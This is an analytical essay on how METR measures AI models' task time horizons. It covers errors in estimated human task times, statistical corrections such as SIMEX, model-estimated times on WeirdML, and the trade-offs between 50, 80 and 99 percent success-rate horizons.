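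Suppose that models go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in 21 months, which is three doublings of seven months each. If the eight-hour tasks would really take a typical contractor 16 hours, there were four doublings of a little over five months each. If they would take only four hours, there were two doublings of ten and a half months each.

Kwa answers that the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with task length would hardly change the doubling time. That range is about 13 doublings, and one more or one fewer makes little difference to the trend since 2019, but it makes a large difference to the trend over the past year or two, which includes only a few doublings. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem. METR has no timings for most of the longer tasks, so if it has consistently overestimated or underestimated their lengths,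 it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Forecasters care a great deal about that acceleration, and METR could check it with even a dozen or so good timings of long tasks.

### Getting more timings

Some forecasters who rely on METR's graph propose that every benchmark builder time people on at least a sample of tasks, and publish how skilled those people were, how long they took and what their time costs on the market. Analysts could then calculate time horizons from any benchmark and pool them. Another suggestion is to also report how long people take when working with the best available AI.

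*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI developers' tests of dangerous biology and chemistry capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with the standard. The developers included many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. The reports came out before the standard, so the comparison shows how far usual practice was from it, but not whether developers would follow it. Most benchmarks consist of short questions, so timing people on all of them would still leave a gap in human times for tasks longer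 than eight hours.

Some people doubt that long tasks are hard to come by. One outside contributor who wrote a task of about 20 hours for METR said that writing it took less than 20 hours, and that plenty of hobbyist puzzle and game designers would do the same for a couple of thousand dollars. Most of the effort went into meeting METR's format requirements and into recruiting and managing a person to test the task. This agrees with the numbers from METR, which had 31 long tasks but lacked people to do them. The contributor also worried about relying on times supplied by task writers and testers, who may have a financial or ideological interest in reporting long ones. Paying outsiders for tasks would therefore help most if METR handled the timing itself, or paid a second person who doesn't know the writer's estimate.

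An evaluator with a fixed budget also has to choose between timing three people on each of thirty tasks and timing one person on each of ninety. Ninety tasks would usually give a better estimate of a model's time horizon, because models' results vary so much between tasks of the same length, as long as the errors in single timings are random. Repeated timings are more useful for finding out how much people differ, or whether the more able people ended up with the harder tasks.

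### Work that takes a team a month

Kwa points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most things that take people months involve working with others. Such work probably has no single human completion time. If four people finish a project in a 40-hour week, it takes 40 working hours but 160 hours of labour. One person doing it alone might need 300 hours because they would have to learn three other specialties, or only 120 because they would have no meetings. A team project also falls between the serial work that METR's horizon covers and the separable work that it excludes, since only some of the project can run in parallel.

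Supervision causes a similar difficulty. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or without any feedback. We can't tell from METR's measurements, because none of its tasks have the AI go back and forth with a human. Goals also shift over a long project, and Lee notes that people may not agree at the end on whether it was done well. Two teams given the same brief could therefore stop at different points, each believing it had finished.

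Even working alone, a contractor who starts a month-long task as a newcomer will know the project well by the end, so the recorded time includes both the learning and the work. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 working hours, about a month, as a milestone partly because new employees begin to complete their onboarding around then. An evaluator could still time such projects, but would have to fix the size of the team, its members' familiarity with the project, the amount of supervision and the test for being finished. Changing any of these would change the number of hours.

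## Estimating human time when nobody has been timed

Human times are estimated for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated times across all tasks at 29 percent, or about 66 tasks, which leaves about 40 among the 197 tasks under eight hours. So roughly one in five of the shorter tasks has an estimated time, compared with more than four in five of the long tasks, which mostly determine a strong model's horizon.

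### Judgements and quality checks

When METR has no usable timing for a task, one of its researchers usually estimates how long it would take, sometimes after consulting an expert in the field.

For some tasks, METR instead uses the time from a quality check, in which someone works through the task to find out whether it can be done and whether the scoring works. This time comes from a real attempt, but the conditions may differ from those of a baseline. A tester who knows the intended solution, or can ask the task's author for help, will finish sooner than a contractor would, while one who keeps stopping to write down faults will take longer. One person's time under such conditions is probably still better than a guess, but an evaluator should record which kind of time each task has.

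### How far off the estimates are

In his March note for METR, Barry measured the error in METR's estimates using tasks that had both an estimate and at least one successful timing. METR had made the estimates before the timings. About 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the task's true length, which Barry took from the timings. Barry also measured the error in a single timing by comparing each person's time with the geometric mean for the task, using tasks that several people had finished. About 80 percent of single timings were within a factor of 3 of that mean.

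Barry treats both errors as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm is 1.05 for an estimate and 0.78 for a single timing. The middle 80 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, which for an estimate corresponds to a factor of exp(1.28 × 1.05), or about 3.8, in either direction. If a researcher estimates that a task takes 20 hours, the 80 percent range runs from 20 / 3.8 to 20 × 3.8, or roughly 5 to 77 hours. Averaging n timings divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so three timings reduce it from 0.78 to 0.45.

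| Where the 20-hour figure comes from | Standard deviation of the log error | 80 percent factor | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 5 to 77 hours |
| One successful timing | 0.78 | 2.7 | 7 to 54 hours |
| Three successful timings | 0.45 | 1.8 | 11 to 36 hours |

On these figures, a single timing provides about as much information as 1.8 independent estimates. A 40-hour timing costs thousands of dollars, while an expert can probably estimate the same task in an hour or so.

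However, Barry could only check estimates for tasks that people had finished, and METR paid contractors for at most eight hours. If a researcher estimated six hours for a task that really takes 30, almost nobody would have finished it, so it would never have entered the comparison. The check therefore misses the worst underestimates and doesn't show how accurate estimates are for 40-hour tasks. Barry saw no clear sign that the spread in people's times changed from task to task, which is some reason to expect a similar spread on longer tasks, but that finding concerns measured times, not estimates.

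### Why the longest estimates tend to be too long

Even if researchers overestimate task times as often as they underestimate them, the longest estimates will mostly be too high. A suite has many more short tasks than long ones, so there are more chances for a short task to get a long estimate than for a long task to get a short one.

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that really take five hours and 10 that really take 20. With an error of 1.05, a researcher will estimate 20 hours or more for about 9 of the five-hour tasks and about 5 of the 20-hour tasks. About 9 of the 14 tasks with estimates that high will therefore really take five hours. If the evaluator had three timings for each task, the expected number of five-hour tasks in that group would be 0.1.

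According to Cotra, TH1.1 had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. This is strong evidence that the model can do tasks METR's researchers consider long. But some of the 19 probably take less than eight hours, and the model is more likely to have solved those.

The strength of the effect depends on how the tasks were obtained. If an evaluator asks for fifty tasks of about 40 hours each, few of them will be five-hour tasks that someone badly overestimated. The highest estimates among the fifty will still tend to be too high, but the estimates as a group could be too high or too low.

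Errors in the human times flatten the success curve. Some tasks with long estimates are really short, and models pass them, which raises the apparent success rate at the long end. Some tasks with short estimates are really long, and models fail them, which lowers it at the short end. The flatter curve makes the 50 percent horizon too long for a model near the top of the suite, and the 80 percent horizon too short for nearly all models.

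Barry's simplest correction was to relabel every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' 50 percent horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent, and some remained above eight hours. Barry takes this as a sign that the high figures don't come from grossly overestimating how long the longest tasks take. This is weak reassurance, though, because no task is longer than eight hours after the relabelling, so any horizon above that is extrapolated beyond the data.

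### Adding noise in order to subtract it

SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", is a statistical method for estimating what a result would be without errors in the human times, even when the true times are unknown. The analyst adds increasing amounts of noise to the times, records how the result changes, and extends the pattern back to the point where the times would contain no error.

Barry applied it to METR's data as follows. For each level of added noise, he made 200 altered copies of the data, multiplying every human time by a random factor. The factors varied more for estimated tasks than for timed ones, in line with the standard deviations above, and less for tasks with several timings. He left the very short SWAA tasks alone. Then he fitted the success curves to every copy and described the results with the equation

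horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(βλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, where λ = 1 adds as much noise variance as the data already contain, and β is how strongly the horizon responds. The existing noise disappears at λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by exp(−β).

For Opus 4.6, removing the existing noise lowers the horizon from the observed 11 hours 59 minutes to a corrected 7 hours 38 minutes, a factor of 1.57, which implies that β is about 0.45. On the fitted curve, adding the same amount of noise again would raise the observed horizon by the same factor, to nearly 19 hours.

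| Way of fitting the curve | Corrected 50 percent horizon, all tasks | Change | Corrected 50 percent horizon, private tasks only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 5 h 20 min | −26% |
| Standard curve with at least a 0.5 percent chance of failure | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 5 h 9 min | −26% |
| One slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 5 h 36 min | −3% |
| Weibull curve, taken from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 5 h 13 min | −30% |

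Barry concludes that allowing for the noise could cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by roughly 25 to 40 percent under the standard model. The correction also brings the four methods much closer together. On all tasks, their estimates ranged from a little over 8 hours to 12 hours before it, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The single-slope estimate hardly changes, probably because noise inflates a model's horizon by flattening its curve, and a slope shared with about twenty other models can't flatten much to fit one of them.

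The correction is very uncertain for any one model. When Barry added as much noise as the data already had, the Opus 4.6 horizon rose by anywhere from zero to 150 percent across the middle 95 percent of noisy copies. He therefore can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent. SIMEX failed with one of the smoothing methods because some fitted curves never fell to 50 percent.

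For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise did not substantially change the 50 percent horizon. It lowered the 80 percent horizon of almost every model, and Barry's rough guess is that the 80 percent figures should be about 20 percent higher.

### Asking language models for the times

An evaluator who can't afford to time people can ask language models how long a person would take. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses this method for WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one problem, the solver has to train a program to recognise a shape from 512 points in a plane. Some of the points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise.

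Four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach scores of 25, 50, 70, 90 and 95 percent on each problem. The prompt described the researcher's skills, computer and software, allowed the researcher five scored submissions, and included examples of programs that had reached various scores. The author then fitted success curves much as METR does, treating each score level as a separate task and using all four models' estimates of its length.

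Using these estimated times, the 50 percent horizon rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. METR's horizons are far shorter, at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 14.5 hours for GPT-5 on WeirdML. The tasks are different, so the two sets of horizons needn't match, but there is good reason to doubt the models' time estimates, which sometimes differed from one another by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at them, the author had also estimated times for three of the problems. Those estimates were about a third of the models' at the 25 percent score and an eighth at 95 percent.

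The author thinks the models overestimate most at the highest scores. Someone with weeks to spend on a problem can use methods that the estimate may leave out, such as simulating extra data, working out how the organisers generated the data, or labelling examples by hand. Human estimators can make the same mistake, because they picture the obvious way of doing a task and add up its steps. Longer tasks give people more opportunity to find a shortcut.

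The prompt may have made this worse by instructing the models to give a very large amount of time if a score seemed impossible or extremely unlikely. Such an answer is reasonable as an expression of difficulty but poor as a prediction of hours. All the example programs also came from AI models. If an estimator judges how hard a score is for people partly by how hard it was for AI, the estimated time depends partly on AI performance, and a curve relating the two will fit better than it should.

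When the author scaled the models' estimates to match the three personal ones, the horizons fell by a factor of 3 to 8, which put them close to METR's. The author says this is probably a coincidence. The doubling time rose from 4.8 months to 5.7. With a good measure of human time, GPT-5 should have about the same horizon on the easy score levels as on the hard ones. But its horizon was shorter on the hard levels, and scaling widened the gap. Part of the gap may be real, because a short program that depends on one clever idea can take a person as long to write as a lot of routine code, and AI is much better at the routine code.

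The published interval for Opus 4.6, 21.6 to 62.4 hours, reflects only uncertainty from the choice among the 17 problems. If the models' estimates of human time are three times too long, the horizon is under 13 hours, well below the interval. So WeirdML is much better evidence about the rate of progress than about how many hours of work a model can do.

### The long tasks in TH2

METR's newest suite depends on estimates for tasks well beyond any in TH1.1. Newsroom America reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in one appendix to the November update and time horizon diagnostics in another.

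Anyone quoting a horizon from TH2 should check the first of these for how many people estimated each task, whether they worked independently, and how many of the long tasks somebody has finished under timed conditions. If the estimates for long tasks haven't been checked against timed work, it is sensible to assume an error of at least Barry's factor of about four. A task estimated at 100 hours then has an 80 percent range of about 26 to 384 hours, or from less than a working week to more than two months of full-time work.

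Open-ended tasks are harder to estimate because they have no obvious finishing point. If one expert estimates that designing an experiment takes 10 hours and another says 60, they may disagree about how good the design has to be, not how fast people work. Averaging their estimates would then give the length of a task that neither had in mind, so the evaluator has to settle the required quality before asking for estimates.

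### Errors that all go the same way

SIMEX corrects for random errors but not for an error that all the estimates share. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026, a shared error moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. At the 131-day doubling time METR found on TH1.1, that factor equals about five months of progress. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which equals seven to ten weeks of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

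Barry's correction for noise, SIMEX, lowers the estimate, while the correction for failures raises it. Applying both to Opus 4.6 gives about 10 to 11 hours, close to METR's published 12. The calculation is crude because the two analysts worked separately and their corrections may overlap, but it suggests that 12 hours is less of an overestimate than SIMEX alone implies.

The doubling time is less reliable if the error affects only estimated tasks, because those tend to be the longest tasks. In WeirdML, where the suspected error grows with difficulty, correcting it lengthened the doubling time by 19 percent, about twice the largest change that ErnestScribbler found.

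It is hard to say whether professionals usually overestimate or underestimate how long a task would take. People tend to underestimate the time their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. But the examples above suggest that people and models may overestimate the time somebody else's long task would take.

METR's trial of AI tools shows that experienced people can err in the same direction even about work they have just finished. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower in the first half of 2025. The developers had expected the tools to save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved about a fifth. Taking 20 percent longer while believing you took 20 percent less is an error of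 a factor of 1.5. That is much smaller than Barry's factor of four, but it is an error in the average across developers, so asking more developers wouldn't have removed it. However, they were judging the effect of a tool, which may be harder than judging the length of a task.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and ran into problems that also affect anyone checking time estimates. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so Becker and colleagues could not reliably measure how long each task took. METR also reports that some developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, and concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than it appears in the raw data.

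If professionals increasingly refuse to work without AI, evaluators will find it harder to get unaided timings to check their estimates against. The estimates may also get worse, because experts will have less recent experience doing such work by hand. Company records won't easily fill the gap, because the hours someone logs while supervising three agents at once don't show how long each task would take a person working alone.

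### A procedure for estimating long tasks

An evaluator should first write down exactly whose time is being estimated. WeirdML's prompt is a good example, since it specifies the person's experience, tools, computer and number of attempts, and the score that counts as finished. A contractor new to the project and an employee who maintains it can differ by more than an hour on a five-minute repair, so two experts who picture different people will disagree needlessly.

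Several experts should then estimate each task separately, without seeing one another's answers or any model's results on it. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of their estimates. If their errors were independent, five estimates would be about as good as three timings, with an 80 percent factor of 1.8. But the experts all read the same description and may overlook the same shortcut. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, five estimates give a factor of 2.8, and more estimates cannot bring it below about 2.6. It is therefore worth paying for five experts, but probably not for twenty.

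Each expert should give a single estimate and a range wide enough to contain the true time in four cases out of five. An expert who answers "15 to 25 hours" is claiming to be within a factor of about 1.3, which is more precise than the average of three actual timings. Barry's results suggest that a range from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate would be more realistic.

The most valuable step is to time people on some of the long tasks and compare the results with the estimates. If the evaluator picks ten 40-hour tasks at random and gets one successful timing for each, then with Barry's error figures they would know the typical ratio between estimates and timings to within a factor of about 1.7, with 80 percent confidence. That is easily precise enough to detect an error as large as the one suspected in WeirdML. The timings would cost about $50,000 to $105,000 on METR's pay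 terms, if half of the attempts fail after an average of 20 hours.

The evaluator must choose which long tasks to time before knowing which ones people can finish, and must record an unfinished attempt as taking "more than" the hours worked. Otherwise the comparison leaves out the tasks whose length experts underestimated most. Timing ten short tasks is cheaper, but then the evaluator has to assume that experts estimate long tasks as accurately as short ones.

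If the experts' estimates are typically 1.5 times the measured times, the evaluator divides the remaining estimates by 1.5. The evaluator also checks how often the experts' ranges contained the measured time on the same ten tasks, and widens the other ranges accordingly. The evaluator can then refit the success curve many times, drawing each task's human time from its corrected range, to see how much of the horizon's uncertainty comes from the estimates. Because these draws add noise to times that are already noisy, a strong model's horizon tends to be too long, and SIMEX gives a rough estimate of how much to subtract.

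## Choosing between 50 percent and higher success rates

Even when humans have been timed on the tasks, an evaluator has to choose the success rate at which to measure a model's time horizon. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and about 70 minutes for 80 percent. The choice can also change which model ranks first. When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, tdo noted that Grok 4 had held the previous record at 50 percent, with 1 hour 50 minutes, while o3 and Claude 4 Opus had shared the record at 80 percent, with 20 minutes each.

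### Why METR leads with 50 percent

A test result is most informative when it is hard to predict. If a model nearly always passes tasks of a certain length, the evaluator learns very little from one more pass.

Suppose an evaluator wants to find the length at which a model's success rate falls to p, and runs the model once on each of n tasks of about that length. The measured success rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). On METR's curve, the success rate changes by b·p(1 − p) for each unit of ln t. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the standard error of the logarithm of the horizon:

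1 / (b √(n p(1 − p)))

An evaluator needs the fewest tasks for a given precision at a 50 percent success rate. The same precision takes about one and a half times as many tasks at 80 percent and about 25 times as many at 99 percent.

Broken tasks also distort the horizon least at 50 percent. If 2 percent of tasks are impossible to pass, a model that would succeed on 50 percent of sound tasks scores 49 percent, which barely changes the horizon. The curve is much flatter at 90 percent, so a similarly small drop in the score means a large change in task length. The table assumes a slope b of 0.6, close to METR's value for Opus 4.6.

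| Success rate | Tasks needed for equal precision | Change in the horizon if 2 percent of tasks are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | −7% |
| 80% | 47 | −16% |
| 90% | 83 | −31% |
| 95% | 158 | −57% |
| 99% | 758 | no length reaches 99% |

Kwa and colleagues originally computed 80 percent horizons to check whether their choice of 50 percent affected the trend, and found that it didn't. The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days at 50 percent. METR expects horizons at even higher success rates to follow a similar trend, though it has not measured any. The 50 percent horizon is therefore the natural choice for someone who only wants to know how fast models are improving.

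### Converting between success rates

Setting the success curve equal to p and solving for the task length gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At a success rate of 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. If h is 12 hours (720 minutes) and b is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 720 × (1/4)^1.667, or about 71 minutes.

| Success rate | 1/p − 1 | Horizon if h = 12 hours and b = 0.6 |
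|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1/4 | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 1/9 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 1/19 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 1/99 | 20 seconds |

The 20 seconds in the last row comes from the curve's slope, which depends on results at every task length, rather than from the model's measured success rate on very short tasks. TH1.1 includes 66 tasks of a few seconds each, but one failure among 66 is 1.5 percent, so those tasks can't distinguish a 98 percent success rate from 99 percent. With Barry's altered results for Opus 4.6, in which the model passes every task under 15 minutes, the formula gives a 99 percent horizon of nearly four minutes, 11 times as long.

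The 80 percent horizon has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because h and b fix the entire curve. Kwa pointed out in his January note for METR that better results on tasks at the 20 percent horizon can lower the 80 percent horizon. This happens because the two horizons always multiply to the square of h. In the example, they are 121 hours and 1.19 hours, and their product is 144, or 12 squared. If the model got better at very long tasks, so that its 20 percent horizon doubled while h stayed at 12 hours, its 80 percent horizon would halve, even though the model might be exactly as good at one-hour tasks as before.

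This may explain why the 50 and 80 percent trends seemed to diverge in recent models after years of moving together, as readers of *METR time horizons now 10x year* noticed. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon, within the range that Kwa and colleagues had found. For Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 10, but it falls to about 4.5 when the short-task failures are changed to successes. Much of the gap may therefore come from a flattened curve, rather than from models learning to do some very long tasks without becoming more dependable on shorter ones.

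### How well the 80 percent horizon is measured

In his March note for METR, Barry found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Both changes occur because failures on easy tasks flatten METR's standard curve, and the alternative curves undo that flattening.

The methods give much closer results once Barry corrects for noise in the human times. The 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 is then between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes under five of them. Using only METR's private tasks lowers the range to between 1 hour 1 minute and 1 hour 11 minutes.

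For high success rates, Kwa recommends a spline, a more flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. It could follow the results on short tasks without changing the predictions for long ones. He said METR hadn't used one partly because the 80 percent figure was "kind of an afterthought" and partly because the suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

Nguyen and Fithian dealt with the shortage by fitting one spline shape to all the models together. They also found a way to score an 80 percent horizon directly. Each run that fails on a task shorter than the claimed horizon adds 0.8 points to a penalty, and each run that succeeds on a longer task adds 0.2. The total penalty is lowest when the claimed horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 80 percent. Their splines scored better than the single-slope curve on held-out tasks at both 50 and 80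 percent. However, much of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it is little evidence of how well anyone has measured the strongest models.

When models have saturated a task suite, a higher success rate is useful because it gives a shorter horizon, which is easier to measure. The 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 is at the edge of what TH1.1 can measure, but its 80 percent horizon is among tasks of about an hour, which are far more plentiful and mostly have real timings. If a later model's 80 percent horizon is five to ten times shorter than its 50 percent horizon, evaluators can keep measuring the 80 percent horizon for another two to three doublings after the 50 percent figure becomes unreliable, or about 10 to 14 months at TH1.1's 131-day doubling time. They have to estimate it from success rates on tasks near the 80 percent point, because an estimate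 from METR's two-parameter curve would also depend on the poorly measured long tasks.

### Whether published 80 percent horizons are ten times too long

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, argues that the published 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude. In its statistical model, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

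"80 percent success" can then mean that the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, which the post calls "typical", or on a task picked at random from all those of that length, which it calls "marginal". The success rate is lower on a random task. For example, if a model's curve has a slope of 1 and its chance of success is 80 percent on the average task, its chance is 95 percent on a task one standard deviation easier and 46 percent on one a standard deviation harder. The average over the three is 74 percent, because the harder task lowers the chance by more than the easier one raises it. The tasks have to be shorter for the average to reach 80 percent.

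The post assumed that METR reports roughly the typical horizon and argued that users need the marginal horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had published a horizon of about 15 minutes. The post estimated 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, including the unusually hard ones, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve flatter and the 80 percent horizon shorter. The typical definition would require an average difficulty for each length, which METR never calculates. The post's author accepted that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon, but doubted that it matches the marginal one either.

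Barry had built a similar statistical model and also used the marginal definition, yet his 80 percent horizons for the strongest recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the post overestimates the spread in difficulty because it treats guessed human times like measured ones. If a researcher guesses 10 minutes for a task that takes an hour, the task looks unusually hard for its length only because the guess was too low.

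A simpler reason to doubt the tenfold error comes from one of the methods in Barry's March note, which smooths success rates over tasks of similar length without assuming any formula. It therefore includes both easy and hard tasks, as the marginal definition requires. Undoing the noise correction in its result gives Opus 4.6 an 80 percent horizon of about 67 minutes, almost the same as METR's curve. If the true horizon were a tenth of that, Opus 4.6 would fail a fifth of its runs on seven-minute tasks, and the smoothed success rates would be lower there. METR's 80 percent horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and are probably too low, but an error of a factor of ten is hard to reconcile with the raw success rates.

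The dispute matters less for forecasts than for anyone using the models. By the post's calculations, switching between the two definitions moves the date when models reach a very long horizon by 0.9 years if growth accelerates and by about 1.7 years if it stays exponential.

### What a 99 percent horizon would take

Suppose a model passes every one of n varied tasks of about the same length. If its true success rate were 99 percent, it would do this with probability 0.99^n. An evaluator who wants to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least 99 percent needs this probability to be no more than 0.05:

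n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 tasks

Kwa gives the same figure of roughly 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. If the longest tasks in each band were four times the length of the shortest, covering that range with 300 tasks per band would take about 2,500 tasks.

A model needs a success rate well above 99 percent to be likely to pass this test. A model that succeeds exactly 99 percent of the time would complete 299 tasks without a failure only about once in twenty tries, while one at 99.9 percent would do so about three times in four. If the evaluator allows one failure, the number of tasks required rises to about 470.

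Running the model many times on fewer tasks doesn't help, because runs on the same task mostly agree. The tasks also have to be as varied as the work they represent. Kwa warns that a narrow set could leave out the kind of task the model fails at in actual use. Timing one successful human run on each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, almost as much as all the human work behind METR's original paper.

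Label noise, the share of tasks that are broken, unfair or wrongly scored, makes the measurement impossible long before cost does. If 2 percent of tasks wrongly fail a correct answer, about six of the 299 are faulty, and the chance that a random set of 299 contains none is about one in 400. Kwa says that scores would then stop at 98 percent, every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero, and label noise would have to be far below 1 percent. Even at one faulty task in a thousand, a perfect model would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

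METR removed or changed 68 of its original 170 tasks when it built TH1.1, so 2 percent may well be optimistic for a new suite. An evaluator could inspect every failure by hand and throw out the tasks that wrongly fail a model. But tasks that wrongly pass a model would stay in and make the measured success rate too high, unless somebody also inspected the passes.

METR's formula hides the effect of broken tasks, because its success curve always approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter. The formula therefore gives a 99 percent horizon for any model on any suite, however many tasks are broken.

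### Half the tasks, or half the time

A 50 percent success rate could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, or that it solves every task half the time. GPT-5 fell between these on tasks of around two hours. It always solved roughly a third of them, always failed roughly a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The difference matters to anyone who can run a model more than once on the same task. The table shows the share of tasks a model solves at least once, assuming that GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt at the third of tasks where its results were mixed.

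| Attempts | Every task solved half the time | Half the tasks always solved | GPT-5's thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 50% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% | 67% |

Retrying GPT-5 helps, but most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. Someone with a recurring job should therefore test the model on that job. A few runs will often show whether it is among the third of tasks that the model always passes, and the 50 percent figure then no longer applies to it.

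However, METR runs each task only about six to eight times, so a model may fail every run of a task it can sometimes solve. If it has a 5 percent chance of success on each run, it will fail all eight about two times in three. The right-hand column could then keep rising slowly over hundreds of attempts.

### Comparing models with people at each length

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* questions the use of any fixed success rate. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so if human-level AI has to succeed half the time at every length, even people might not qualify. METR's curve for its own contractors implies a success rate of about 3 percent on month-long tasks. (That counts all 720 hours of the month. For 167 working hours, the same curve gives about 7 percent.)

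The post proposes comparing each model with the human success rate at the same task length. The model's horizon is then the length at which the two success curves cross, with the model doing better on shorter tasks and people doing better on longer ones. If the model's curve has horizon h and slope b, and the human curve has horizon H and slope B, they cross where

ln t = (b ln h − B ln H) / (b − B)

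For METR's contractors, H is 98 minutes and B is about 0.56. For GPT-5, h is 137 minutes and b is about 0.84. The curves cross at about four and a half hours, twice GPT-5's ordinary horizon.

On this measure, horizons had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months on METR's. Then METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve is almost exactly as steep as the human one. That makes b − B nearly zero, which puts the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post warns against taking this figure literally, but interprets it as a sign that the model had caught up with METR's contractors on tasks of every practical length.

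The post also includes a calculation that assumes stronger humans. METR's human curve gives people a 22 percent chance of success on 16-hour tasks. Raising this to 50 percent lowers the Opus 4.5 horizon from 444 billion minutes to 35.9. The table shows reconstructions of the three curves.

| Human time | METR's contractors | Stronger humans (assumed) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84% | 88% | 91% |
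| 1 hour | 57% | 74% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 56% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

The model's success rates are the same in both comparisons, and at one hour it is only about three percentage points behind the stronger humans. The horizon falls by a factor of 12 billion because the two curves are nearly parallel, so a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. The success rates in the table are far more stable than the crossing point, so an evaluator who wants a human comparison should report those rates.

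The data on human success rates are also weak. Because METR pays people for at most eight hours, their success rate on 16-hour tasks mostly reflects METR's budget and their willingness to continue unpaid. The assumed 50 percent may be closer to what a well-paid expert would achieve, but nobody has measured that. The post is right that people don't succeed at everything either, but to use that fact, evaluators would need to pay people to keep working on long tasks and record how often they finish.

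### Matching the success rate to the decision

A 50 percent success rate is often enough when checking the AI's work takes much less time than doing the task. Suppose a task would take a person t hours, checking takes c hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and the person does the task from scratch if the AI fails. Delegating then saves p × t − c hours on average, so it saves time whenever p is greater than c/t. For an eight-hour task with a half-hour check, a 50 percent success rate saves three and a half hours on average, and even a 20 percent rate saves about an hour. If the check takes four hours, a 50 percent rate saves no time on average.

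This leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and waiting. Kwa adds that doubling a model's horizon doesn't double how much work it can take over, because its failures on longer tasks will probably be more complicated and take more human labour to fix. For someone deciding whether to delegate eight-hour tasks, the success rate at eight hours is more useful than a horizon at any fixed success rate. Nguyen and Fithian plot success rates at seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

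Unsupervised use needs a much higher success rate. If nobody checks the work and each failure costs F times as much as the task is worth, delegation is worthwhile only when the success rate p is above 1 − 1/F. For example, if a failure costs 50 times the value of the task, the model has to succeed more than 98 percent of the time. Kwa also says that tasks require a rate of 98 percent or more when reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. One reader of *METR time horizons now 10x year* adds to these tasks operations that are expensive whether or not they succeed, such as moving a large ship.

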